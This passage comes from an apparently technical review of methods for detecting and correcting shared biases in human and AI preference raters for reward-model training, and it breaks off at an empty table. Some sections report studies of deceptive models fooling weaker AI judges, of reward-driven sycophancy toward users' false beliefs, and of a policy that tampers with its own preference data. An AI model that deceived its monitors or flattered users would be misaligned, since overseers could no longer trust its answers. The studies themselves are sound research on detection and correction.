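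*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a payment scheme for preference comparisons, with RLHF as one intended use. It requires no forecasts, and each person needs to judge only one pair. Suppose a rater compares responses A and B and prefers A. The scheme uses comparisons from two other raters, one who compared a third response, C, with B and one who compared C with A. It pays the first rater if C beat B and charges her the same amount if C beat A. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A, so an honest rater gains money on average. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models that includes Bradley-Terry, a rater maximizes her expected payment by answering honestly when everyone else does.

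A shared length bias fits the model perfectly, because it only adds a constant to the score of every long response. Honest but biased raters would be paid the most, and a rater who wasn't swayed by padding would tend to lose money on pairs where length swayed the others.

Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on existing data about sushi preferences and music listening, and found that honest answers would have earned more than dishonest ones. No published trial appears to have had human raters forecast each other's choices, or earn peer-prediction payments, while producing preference comparisons for a reward model. The support for using either method with human raters in reward learning therefore comes from theory and from experiments on other tasks.

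### Peer prediction with language models

Researchers have tried peer prediction on language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a third model, the expert, to predict another model's answer:

score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

The reasoning is that a truthful, informative answer makes other answers easier to predict than a misleading one does. For example, someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

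The main experiment used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of a model of that size answer the questions, with one copy instructed to deceive, and scored the answers using an expert with only 135 million parameters. Training the less accurate model to prefer higher-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on an AI judge's verdicts, even when the judge had seven billion parameters. In a separate test, AI judges facing deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert.

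This is good evidence that a weak model can help detect lies when most of the other answers are honest, but it doesn't show that the method detects mistakes that all the models share. The first proof assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all the models agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues' second proof relaxes this to cover large groups of models whose beliefs vary, as long as they are drawn from the same population. Neither proof requires the beliefs to be true, because an "honest" answer is whatever the model privately believes. If all the models hold the same misconception, each one's answer may help the expert predict the others'. The proofs also don't cover models that collude.

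Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian Truth Serum to reduce sycophancy in a small language model. They gave the model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion, and sampled 64 responses to each. Every response contained an answer and a forecast of how people would answer. They treated the 64 responses as a crowd, scored each one, and trained the model to produce high-scoring responses, without using any correct answers. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

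It isn't clear that the method worked for the reasons the theory gives. Rewarding only the forecasts, which doesn't directly score the answers, reduced sycophancy nearly as much, and the researchers can't explain why. Rewarding only surprisingly popular answers made the model give the same answer to everything. Of four other models, only one became significantly less sycophantic on these questions, and only with one of the two prompts. The researchers also ran each experiment just once, and the training took about 80 times as much computation as simpler methods that use correct answers.

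The success on the first model probably depended on the model already knowing many of the answers. It was right more often when the user expressed no opinion, which means that much of its sycophancy consisted of abandoning answers it would otherwise have given. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the same reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. If raters sincerely judge agreeable answers to be better, they are more like a model with wrong beliefs than one that hides correct beliefs.

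### When the crowd has no hidden knowledge

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule on five open language models. They asked yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, sampling 25 answers from each model. They also had the models predict how other language models would answer. None of the five ways of combining answers, including the surprisingly popular rule and majority vote, consistently beat taking a single answer.

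On 100 factual questions, the rule's accuracy was within about two percentage points of majority vote for every model. On 35 expert questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, it was right only 8% to 29% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. With answers pooled across all five models, the opposite rule, which chooses the answer that was less popular than forecast, was right 80% of the time. But the opposite rule did no better than chance on the other sets of questions, and 35 questions is a small sample, so these results don't justify reversing the rule. Still, if the link between surprise and truth can change direction from one task to another, an auditor can't rely on it without checking.

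The models forecast each other's answers much better than they judged which answers were correct. But the rule also needs a minority of respondents who know the right answer, and these models, whose errors are strongly correlated, seldom provided one. Human crowds may do better, because a large crowd is more likely to include someone who knows about Harrisburg. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using forecasts of strong agreement to choose which questions to check with outside evidence. This would also be a cautious way to use raters' forecasts.

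### How to test the rule on raters

A trial should start with pairs whose better response is known, such as summaries that an expert has checked against their sources. In half of the pairs, the longer summary would be more accurate. In the other half, it would contain an error that only some raters are likely to catch. The auditor would ask each rater which summary is more accurate and what percentage of other raters will choose each one. If longer summaries get at least as large a share of the votes when they contain an error, forecasts can't help. If they get a smaller share, the auditor can check whether the average forecasts fall between the two vote shares and whether the rule makes fewer mistakes than the majority.

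Thinking about other people's choices might change a rater's own, so some randomly chosen raters should vote without making forecasts. The trial would also have to be fairly large. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, a study with 50 questions and 30 respondents showed a statistically significant advantage over majority vote only 40% of the time.

A successful trial would justify trying the rule on similar summaries that no expert has checked, where some raters are again likely to notice what others miss. It would give much less reason to use the rule for list formatting or a warm tone. If 90% of raters choose the list and they predict that 95% will, the plain version is surprisingly popular, but raters may only be slightly overestimating how much other people like lists.

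## Separating quality from bias with statistical models and a few checked judgements

An auditor can also fit a statistical model to the votes or scores raters have already given. Those data alone can't separate a shared bias from quality, as the section on comparisons showed, so every such model relies on an assumption about how raters' errors are related. A few judgements from outside the panel can test or replace that assumption.

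### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The Dawid-Skene model, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, estimates each rater's accuracy without known right answers. It treats the right answer as a hidden variable and assumes that, given this answer, raters err independently. It therefore attributes any agreement between two raters beyond chance to both tracking the right answer.

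Three raters are enough to show the calculation. Suppose one response in each pair is better, and rater i picks it with probability pᵢ whichever response it is. With independent errors,

2 × (agreement of raters i and j) − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1) × (2pⱼ − 1)

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, so the analyst also has to assume that raters do better than chance. The model then weights each vote by the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, so rater 1's vote counts about as much as the other two combined.

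These estimates go wrong when raters share an error. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, 20 had a cue that misled most raters. Suppose the cue misleads two raters and a third ignores it. The two misled raters agree with each other on 65% of pairs and with the third on only 57%, so the model wrongly estimates that the third is the least accurate.

| Rater | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
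| Swayed by the cue (two raters) | 63% | 77% |
| Not swayed | 75% | 62% |

The model ranks the best rater last and gives her vote less than half the weight of either of the others. If all three raters ignore quality and choose the longer response 85% of the time, the model estimates that each is 85% accurate, but this figure only measures how often they choose the longer response.

With three raters, the auditor can't detect shared bias from a poor fit, because the three agreement rates are just enough to determine the three accuracies and leave nothing to check the model against. Adding raters helps little. With four swayed raters, the model predicts that all four will agree on 36.0% of pairs, and they agree on 36.1%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 70,000 pairs, whereas about 75 pairs with known answers would be enough to tell an accuracy of 63% from one of 77%.

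### The warning from medical testing

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate imperfect tests for a disease that has no definitive test. They use *latent class models*, in which each patient's true disease status is hidden. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives general formulas for three tests with independent errors, but warns that these formulas have no basis when the errors are dependent. Dependence is common because tests often work in similar ways. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests may measure the same biomarker or all miss mild cases.

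Later models allow for dependence, but the analyst has to choose what kind. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong choice can bias the estimates of how often each test is right and how common the disease is. They also showed that with few tests, models with different kinds of dependence may fit the data about equally well, which would leave the researcher with several sets of accuracy estimates and no statistical reason to prefer one. *Latent Class Analysis*, on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to distinguish with ten or fewer tests. The preference datasets described earlier have only three to five votes per pair.

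A model that treats positively correlated errors as independent will generally make tests look too accurate. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* makes this point about genetic tests, though it found no convincing evidence of correlated errors in its own data. Independence is therefore sometimes a reasonable assumption, but it is hard to defend for raters who may all like long answers.

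Albert and Dodd later studied the case where researchers have the definitive result for a fraction of patients. According to the NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, having it for even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. But those patients came from the population under study, and for advice or open-ended writing, no pair may have a definitive result.

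### CARE: quality plus shared factors

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) directly models the errors shared by a panel of AI judges that give numerical scores. It treats each judge's scores as the result of a hidden quality factor, noise, and one or more hidden *confounders*, such as a preference for length.

The method starts from the covariances between judges' scores and inverts them to get a *precision matrix*. An entry near zero in this matrix means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known. The software then looks for two matrices that reproduce it:

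precision matrix = S − L

S is *sparse* (mostly zeros) and represents direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. L has *low rank*, meaning it can be built from a few patterns. Each pattern gives every judge a weight and represents a hidden factor that affects many judges at once. The software penalises both links in S and patterns in L, so it tends to find explanations with few of either.

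CARE-SVD, one of two ways to get a quality score from L, is for continuous scores. It extracts the patterns in L in order of strength, treats the strongest as quality, and combines the judges' scores using their weights in that pattern.

CARE-Tensor is for cases where quality is good or bad and a confounder is present or absent, so each response is in one of four states. It uses S to sort the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. For every trio with one judge from each group, it multiplies the three scores and averages the product over all responses. These averages are enough to estimate how each judge scores responses in each state, much as three raters were enough for Dawid-Skene. The method then calculates the probability that a response is in one of the good states. It needs three-way products because different mixtures of the factors can fit the pairwise products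 equally well. Three-way products add no information when scores are normally distributed, which is why the simpler method is used for continuous scores.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small open models. Five of the datasets contain preference comparisons. The table shows how often each way of combining the judges matched the reference choice.

| | Chatbot Arena | PKU (better) | PKU (safer) | SHP | Summaries |
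|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7% | 70.1% | 69.8% | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| Simple average | 55.1% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 63.4% | 68.3% |
| Dawid-Skene | 54.6% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| CARE-SVD | 58.0% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| CARE-Tensor | 56.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority vote and simple averaging on all five datasets. Dawid-Skene fell about 15 points below majority vote on both PKU datasets, which could happen if it gave the most weight to judges that shared an error.

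CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. The paper's headline error reduction of up to 26.8% is relative to majority vote on UltraFeedback, where the average distance from the reference score fell from 0.851 to 0.623. Simple averaging achieved 0.686, so CARE-SVD's error was only 9% lower than that. GPT-4 supplied at least part of UltraFeedback's reference scores, which makes them a doubtful standard for biases that AI judges share.

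These results depended on reference labels, even though the method itself doesn't use any. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset and chose the penalties that worked best on that portion. Someone without reference labels would have to guess both the penalties and which version of the method to use, since CARE-SVD did worse than majority vote on three of the five preference datasets. Most of the reference labels were human judgements, so any bias that people share with AI judges counted as correct.

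Afrin and Shihab used CARE-SVD to combine scores from five reward models, which each scored 32 answers to school maths problems. The answer with the highest combined score was correct for 9.2% of problems with CARE-SVD and 10.0% when the scores were simply averaged. The test used 120 problems and a weak model to write the answers, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### How CARE decides which factor is quality

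The scores alone don't identify which factor is quality and which is a confounder, so Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest variation shared across judges, while confounders are weaker or affect only some judges. This worked in the four of their six rating datasets that produced more than one factor. In each, the strongest factor matched the reference scores best.

Another test of CARE planted a bias by adding two simple programs, whose scores depended on a response's length or on particular words, to ten AI judges and two human annotators. In the strongest factor, the humans had weights of 0.34, the best AI judges 0.66 to 0.80, and the programs below 0.10. In the second factor, the length program had a weight of 0.74 and one small AI judge 0.60, while the humans were below 0.08. CARE did separate length from quality here, but only one program and one small model relied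 heavily on length, so the test doesn't show whether CARE can separate out a bias that every judge has.

Suppose judge k gives a response the score

aₖ × (Q + λC)

where Q is the response's quality, C is how strongly it has the cue, λ is the weight of the cue, and aₖ is how widely the judge spreads scores. If λ is the same for all judges, quality and cue affect the scores only through the sum Q + λC. With λ = 0.5, a response with quality 2 and a cue strength of 2 gets the same score from every judge as a response with quality 3 and no cue. No analysis of the scores can show that one is better. CARE would find a single factor, Q + 0.5C, and treat it as quality.

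If λ differs between judges, the scores contain two factors, but these may not be quality and the cue. The table shows what CARE-SVD's basic rule would extract from hypothetical panels in which half the judges have one value of λ and half have another. In these panels, all judges respond equally to quality and are equally noisy, and quality and the cue are unrelated and vary by the same amount.

| λ in the two halves | Simple average | Strongest factor | Remaining factor |
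|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Q + 0.5C | Q + 0.5C | none |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | Q + 0.5C | Q + 0.57C | C − 0.57Q |
| 1 and 3 | Q + 2C | Q + 2.4C | Q − 0.4C |

When half the judges respond to the cue with strength 0.1 and the other half with strength 0.9, the strongest factor is slightly more biased than a simple average. This is because judges who respond strongly to the cue give more variable scores, and the rule gives variable judges more weight. When the strengths are 1 and 3, the strongest factor, which CARE would treat as quality, is mostly the cue, and the factor it would discard as a confounder is mostly quality.

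The mixing happens because many different pairs of factors fit the same covariances. To single out one pair, Zhao and colleagues assume that the two sets of weights are *orthogonal*, meaning that the products of each judge's quality weight and confounder weight sum to zero across judges. If every judge responds positively to quality, the products can sum to zero only if some judges favour the confounder and others penalise it. A bias that all the judges share violates this condition, so the calculation moves the shared part into the quality factor. In the planted-bias test, the products of the published weights sum to almost exactly zero. For a shared bias, assuming orthogonality amounts to assuming that the judges are right on average, which is what an auditor is trying to check.

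In the paper's simulation, when most of the judges' scores depended on a confounder, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance as the confounder grew stronger. CARE-Tensor, which doesn't need orthogonal weights, stayed accurate. However, the researchers specified how to group the judges and used some labelled examples to identify which recovered states were good.

Zhao and colleagues suggest two other ways to choose the quality factor. One is to prefer a factor whose weights are spread evenly across competent judges, but a bias shared by all of them would also pass this test. The other is to choose the factor that agrees best with a small set of human ratings. That would correct a swap, but it can't recover pure quality when both factors are mixtures. An auditor could instead use the checked ratings to find the best combination of factors. With values of 0.1 and 0.9, subtracting 0.57 times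 the remaining factor from the strongest one leaves only Q, but with 0.5 and 0.5 there is no second factor to subtract.

### Why one noisy anchor misleads and two can help

Checked judgements also contain errors, and an error in the anchor looks like an error that all the judges share (see the section on agreement).

Let e be the panel's average error on a response and η the anchor's error. Comparing the panel with the anchor gives e − η, and if the two errors are independent, its variance is the variance of e plus the variance of η. Afrin and Shihab remove the excess with a second anchor, whose error is η′. For each response they multiply the two measured errors:

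(e − η) × (e − η′) = e² − eη′ − eη + ηη′

If all three errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms average zero as well. What remains is the variance of e.

In a simulation of four judges, the true variance of their average error was 0.625. As the variance of the anchors' noise increased from 0 to 1, the estimate from a single anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63, while the estimate from two anchors stayed at 0.62.

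Independence from the panel matters as much as independence between the anchors. In the simulation, 0.5 of the variance came from an error that all four judges shared. If one of the two anchors had the same error and the other did not, the error would cancel out when the auditor compared the panel with that first anchor, and the method would give a variance of 0.125, as if the judges shared no error. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge, rather than two related language models. For summaries, an auditor might pair an expert's fact-check with readers' scores on a comprehension quiz.

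A guaranteed upper limit on the panel's error takes a lot of data. On maths problems, with exact answers as one anchor and a reward model as the other, Afrin and Shihab estimated a typical variance of 0.017 from 80 pairs of responses, but had to add a safety margin of 0.61 to allow for chance. They calculated that shrinking the margin to about the size of the estimate would take around 100,000 pairs.

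An auditor who suspects a particular cue needs only one anchor, as long as the anchor's errors are unrelated to that cue. Suppose the panel scores long responses 0.9 points above the anchor on average, and short responses 0.5 points above it. The panel then overrates long responses by 0.4 points relative to short ones. Random noise in the anchor makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. But if the anchor also overrates long responses by 0.3 points relative to short ones, the panel's true bias is 0.7 points.

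### Combining many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

Trusted labels are expensive, so statisticians have developed ways to supplement them with cheap ones. *Prediction-powered inference* measures the cheap labels' average error on items that have both kinds of label, then subtracts it from the estimate based on all the cheap labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer response in 65% of 10,000 pairs, and experts check a random 200 of them. On those 200, the AI judge prefers the longer response 66% of the time and the experts 52%. The judge overstates the figure by 14 points, so the corrected estimate is 65% minus 14 points, or 51%.

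If the judge and the experts disagree on 18% of pairs, this estimate, which uses 200 expert checks, is about as precise as one based on 300 expert checks alone. Adding more AI labels, however many, would not make the estimate much more precise, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the expert checks.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the idea to training. Each training step adjusts the model in a direction calculated from the labels. Earlier methods give the trusted labels full weight and use the cheap ones only to reduce noise. This avoids bias, but the noise can't fall below a floor set by the number of trusted labels. ABC-Align accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. When cheap labels are plentiful, the best weight for the trusted labels is

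a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where n is the number of trusted labels in the step, B is the size of the bias that the cheap labels cause, and S is the noise per trusted label that the cheap labels can't remove. The bias left in the step is (1 − a) × B. If B² equals S/n, the weight is 0.5 and half of the cheap labels' bias remains. With ten times as many trusted labels, the weight rises to 0.91 and only 9% remains. In practice B and S are unknown, so the method adjusts the weights as training goes on.

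In the main reward-model experiment, human labels covered 1% to 10% of the training pairs. Simulated labels, made by flipping some of the human choices at random, covered the rest. With 1% human labels and 20% of the simulated labels flipped, ABC-Align predicted 77% of held-out human choices. An unbiased method, PP-SSL, predicted 70%, and training on the human labels alone gave 64%. Random flips don't favour any particular kind of response, so these results provide little evidence about shared bias.

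In a second, more relevant experiment, Frankel and colleagues used other reward models to supply the cheap labels. They report that these models disagreed with people mainly on features such as verbosity and formatting. Human labels covered 5% of the pairs. The table shows accuracy on held-out human choices.

| Cheap labels' agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction (PP-SSL) | ABC-Align |
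|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (untrained model) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without correction did worse than using the human labels alone once agreement fell to 66%. ABC-Align did best throughout, but its five-point gain over human labels alone in the last row is puzzling. Labels from an untrained model that agrees with people half the time should carry no information about preferences, so the gain probably has some other cause.

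For an auditor, the main limitation is that the trusted labels were people's preferences. ABC-Align can reduce a bias that an AI judge has and people don't, but it would preserve a bias that people share, and reproducing that bias would raise its measured accuracy on held-out human choices. When Frankel and colleagues trained a model to solve school maths problems, they instead took the trusted labels from a program that checked the answers. The model trained with ABC-Align again did best, solving 72.1% of new problems when 5% of the training problems had checked answers. With trusted labels from such a program, the method can correct biases that all raters share, but only on tasks that a program can check.

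### Does a bias measured on checkable tasks carry over?

An auditor who uses ground truth from other tasks to correct ratings of advice or summaries has to assume that the bias is similar on both kinds of task. If raters treat length as a sign of effort, they probably do so on every task. Some properties of a panel also look stable, since the nine AI judges in the section on agreement were worth about two independent votes on both tasks they judged. But both tasks had answer keys, and judges can share errors to the same degree on two tasks even when different cues cause the errors on each.

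The evidence that bias changes from one setting to another is stronger. Among the students who classified blood cells, changing only the share of cancerous cells reversed the direction of the bias. Preferences for responses that agree with the user also varied by topic, and the pattern differed between Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF.

In a comparison for AI judges, Afrin and Shihab had two reward models from different families, both possible anchors, score eight answers to each prompt. On maths problems with at least one correct answer among the eight, the models ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time, and their scores had a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21. If two anchors both measure quality and their errors are independent, their scores should be positively correlated. At least one of these models seems to have failed as an anchor on open-ended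 prompts, despite doing reasonably well on maths. The comparison covers only two anchors and one small model writing the answers, but it gives a clear reason not to choose an anchor by its performance on checkable tasks.

An auditor can test whether a bias carries over from one task to another by using two tasks with known answers. The same raters might compare solutions to maths problems and summaries that an expert has checked against their sources. The longer response would be better in half of the pairs for each task and worse in the other half. The auditor would estimate the length bias from the maths pairs and use it to correct the votes on the summaries before looking at the expert's answers. If the bias is 0.8 in log-odds on maths and 0.5 on summaries, the correction leaves a bias of 0.3 against longer summaries.

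An auditor can use two tasks to show that the assumption fails, but not to determine how far off it might be on a third. Suppose the auditor measures the bias on five checkable tasks and gets 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1, an average of 0.66. If a new task were like a random draw from the same population, the 95% prediction interval for its bias would be −0.3 to 1.6, so even the direction of the bias would be uncertain.

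Uncheckable tasks also aren't a random sample of tasks, because raters have less to go on besides cues such as length. The auditor can imitate this with checkable tasks by keeping the answers but withholding what raters need to check them. One group would judge summaries with the full source document, another with half of it, and a third with none. If the length bias stays about the same across the groups, an estimate from checkable tasks becomes more believable for summaries that nobody has checked. If the bias grows as raters lose access to the source, say from 0.3 to 0.6 to 1.0, an estimate from easily checked tasks is probably too low for uncheckable ones.

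## Measuring what training does with a shared bias

A bias too small to notice in raters' votes can become obvious in a policy trained on them. If raters choose the response with a particular cue 55% of the time, the policy may show that cue in almost nine responses out of ten. An auditor can use this growth to find unsuspected biases, but not to tell whether the raters were wrong.

### How a small tilt grows

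As before, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training reaches its ideal end point, then

new probability of a response = old probability × e^(score / β) / constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two responses differ only in the cue, and the reward model has learned the raters' tilt of 0.2. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the response with the cue by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A policy that showed the cue half the time before training will show it 88% of the time afterward.

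| Raters choose the cue | Tilt | Policy starts at 1% | Starts at 10% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 7% | 45% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 36% | 86% | 98% |
| 69% | 0.8 | 97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a more extreme example. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses, the ideal policy at the same penalty produces it 99.9999% of the time. The paper focuses on the lost preference of the other 20%, but the same arithmetic applies to a bias, so the policy favors the biased response much more strongly than the raters do.

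Real training usually stops short of the ideal end point, so these percentages are a guide to the danger, not a forecast. They also depend heavily on the penalty β. Halving it to 0.05 would take the policy in the first example from 50% to 98%.

### When optimisation makes a feature more common

Responses differ in many ways besides one cue, so an auditor needs a more general condition for growth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive one in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Their β is the inverse of the penalty used here, so their β of 10 is a penalty of 0.1. In the notation used here, each response has a weight of e^(score/β), and

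change in the cue's share = covariance of cue and weight / average weight

The cue counts as 1 if a response has it and 0 if not. Both quantities on the right describe the policy before training. The covariance is positive when responses with the cue have larger weights on average. If p is the cue's starting share, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap between the two groups' average weights. In the first example, the weights are 7.4 with the cue and 1 without it. The change is 0.25 × 6.4 / 4.2, or 0.38, which takes the share from 50% to 88%.

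The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when a policy almost never shows the cue. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident enough to ignore the user's opinion has little sycophancy for training to amplify. This is right for mild optimisation, but a strong tilt can raise the cue's frequency from 1% to 97%, as the table above shows.

With a strong penalty, training makes the cue more common if responses with it score higher on average, but with a weaker penalty a few exceptional responses can reverse this effect. Suppose half of a policy's responses agree with a user's false belief, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the user; 5% of these corrections are excellent and score 3, and the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher average score, and at β = 1 its share rises from 50% to 58%. At β = 0.5 its share falls to 26%, because excellent corrections now make up most of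 the responses. The effect measured under mild optimisation can therefore be the opposite of the effect under stronger training.

### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues also work out when raters' choices produce a reward that favours agreeing with the user. Their bias statistic measures how strongly raters favour the agreeing response in mixed pairs, where one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, this statistic equals the average reward gap between the agreeing and correcting responses.

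This tilt is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreeing responses win most of the votes. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time on nine mixed pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time on the tenth, where that response is absurd. Agreeing responses get 54% of the votes overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 on each of the nine pairs and −4.6 on the tenth, which average to −0.09, so the reward model will on average score agreement slightly lower.

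When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, the proof applies only if the tilt is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. If all the true and predicted choice rates lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, the tilt must be above 0.22. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with larger errors in which the raters' tilt is 0.32 towards agreement and the average reward gap is 0.07 in the opposite direction.

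### A test on factual questions

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement. In some prompts, a user asks a factual question and adds a tentative opinion. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

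The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Most of these questions have a right answer, so rewarding a response for endorsing a wrong one is a mistake regardless of what raters prefer. However, the two sets of instructions may have changed more than agreement. Supportive responses may sound warmer or more assertive, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. They also tested reward models rather than raters, so some of the tilt may come from the reward models' own errors.

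They then checked whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation, using *best-of-N sampling*, in which a policy writes N responses to a prompt and only the one the reward model scores highest is kept. A larger N optimises harder without any training. If a fraction U of the policy's responses score no higher than a given response, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by N × U^(N−1). At N = 16, this is about 14 for a response at the 99th percentile and 0.0005 for one at the median.

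Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by the tilt they had already measured, then sampled new responses from a separate policy and used a reward model to pick the best of N. As N rose, sycophancy increased on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. They had used the same reward model to measure the tilt, so this is good evidence that a measured tilt carries over to another policy's responses, but it doesn't show where the tilt came from. A version of the policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts.

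### Using best-of-N to look for biases

An auditor can also use best-of-N to find cues that nobody has named. The auditor samples 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts and finds the winner among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. Software that proposes features, or a person reading the winners, then lists what becomes more common or rarer as N rises. The list should include what becomes rarer because a bias against hedging, for example, would show up as fewer hedges.

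The baseline should be the policy just before preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that earlier training on example answers can make responses too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and dataset. Comparing the finished policy with the original base model would mix those changes with the effects of the reward.

Best-of-N is much milder than full training. Suppose half the responses contain a cue with a tilt of 0.2, and scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 1.

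| Responses sampled per prompt | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners that have the cue | 50% | 55% | 59% | 62% | 66% |

About 240 prompts are enough to tell 59% from 50%, and the test requires no raters. Training is still likely to push the cue further than any N that is practical to run.

The last step is to ask whether anyone would defend each feature that became more common during training, and by what standard. The increase shows that the reward favors responses with the feature, but not that this preference is wrong. If correct answers become more common, the reward is working as intended. If more responses open by praising the question, someone should be able to explain how the praise helps the user.

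OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company used a similar comparison to trace an odd habit in its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and later models used it even more. Two thirds of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of all responses. The company compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

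A single goblin in an answer could seem charming, and the habit became obvious only as goblins appeared more often. It also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many creature words in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. It doesn't attribute the reward to human raters in its account, so the case supports the method but provides little evidence about shared rater bias.

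### Growth that doesn't start with the raters

Training can make a feature more common in a policy's responses even if raters don't like the feature itself. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) starts from the fact that developers often collect comparisons of the policy's own responses. If the policy writes better responses whenever it includes some feature, raters will prefer those responses for their quality. The feature will then appear more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and the reward model may learn to reward it.

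Hahm and colleagues trained a model to write good responses that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that didn't, mainly when the prompt contained the words "can you". The AI judge GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. The figures were similar for human raters in a survey, at 36% and 1.3%.

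On pairs with similar content, the judge preferred the version without the word "AI" 79% of the time, yet a reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. Training the policy on that reward raised the share of responses mentioning AI from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. Measured quality also rose, so a developer who tracked only quality would have seen only an improvement.

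Hahm and colleagues also tested four external reward models, which preferred responses without the word when content was similar. Best-of-N with these models still made the word more common, because the policy's better responses contained it. When responses with and without the word were made about equally good, the word stopped becoming more common. When responses with the word were only slightly better, the share of responses containing it still rose from 11% to 33% at N = 16.

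The biased comparisons could also affect other models. Two models with no built-in link between the word "AI" and quality used the word more often after training on the biased reward. Its use rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. In another test, the word became more frequent even when only 5% of the comparisons were biased pairs and the rest were ordinary human data.

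Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between cue and quality and leave open whether ordinary training creates one. Weaker links seem likely, since a policy might have learned lists and careful reasoning from the same writers. An auditor who sees a cue become more common should therefore test both the raters and the reward model on matched pairs before blaming the raters.

| Raters favour the cue in matched pairs | Reward model favours it in matched pairs | Likely reason it grows |
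|---|---|---|
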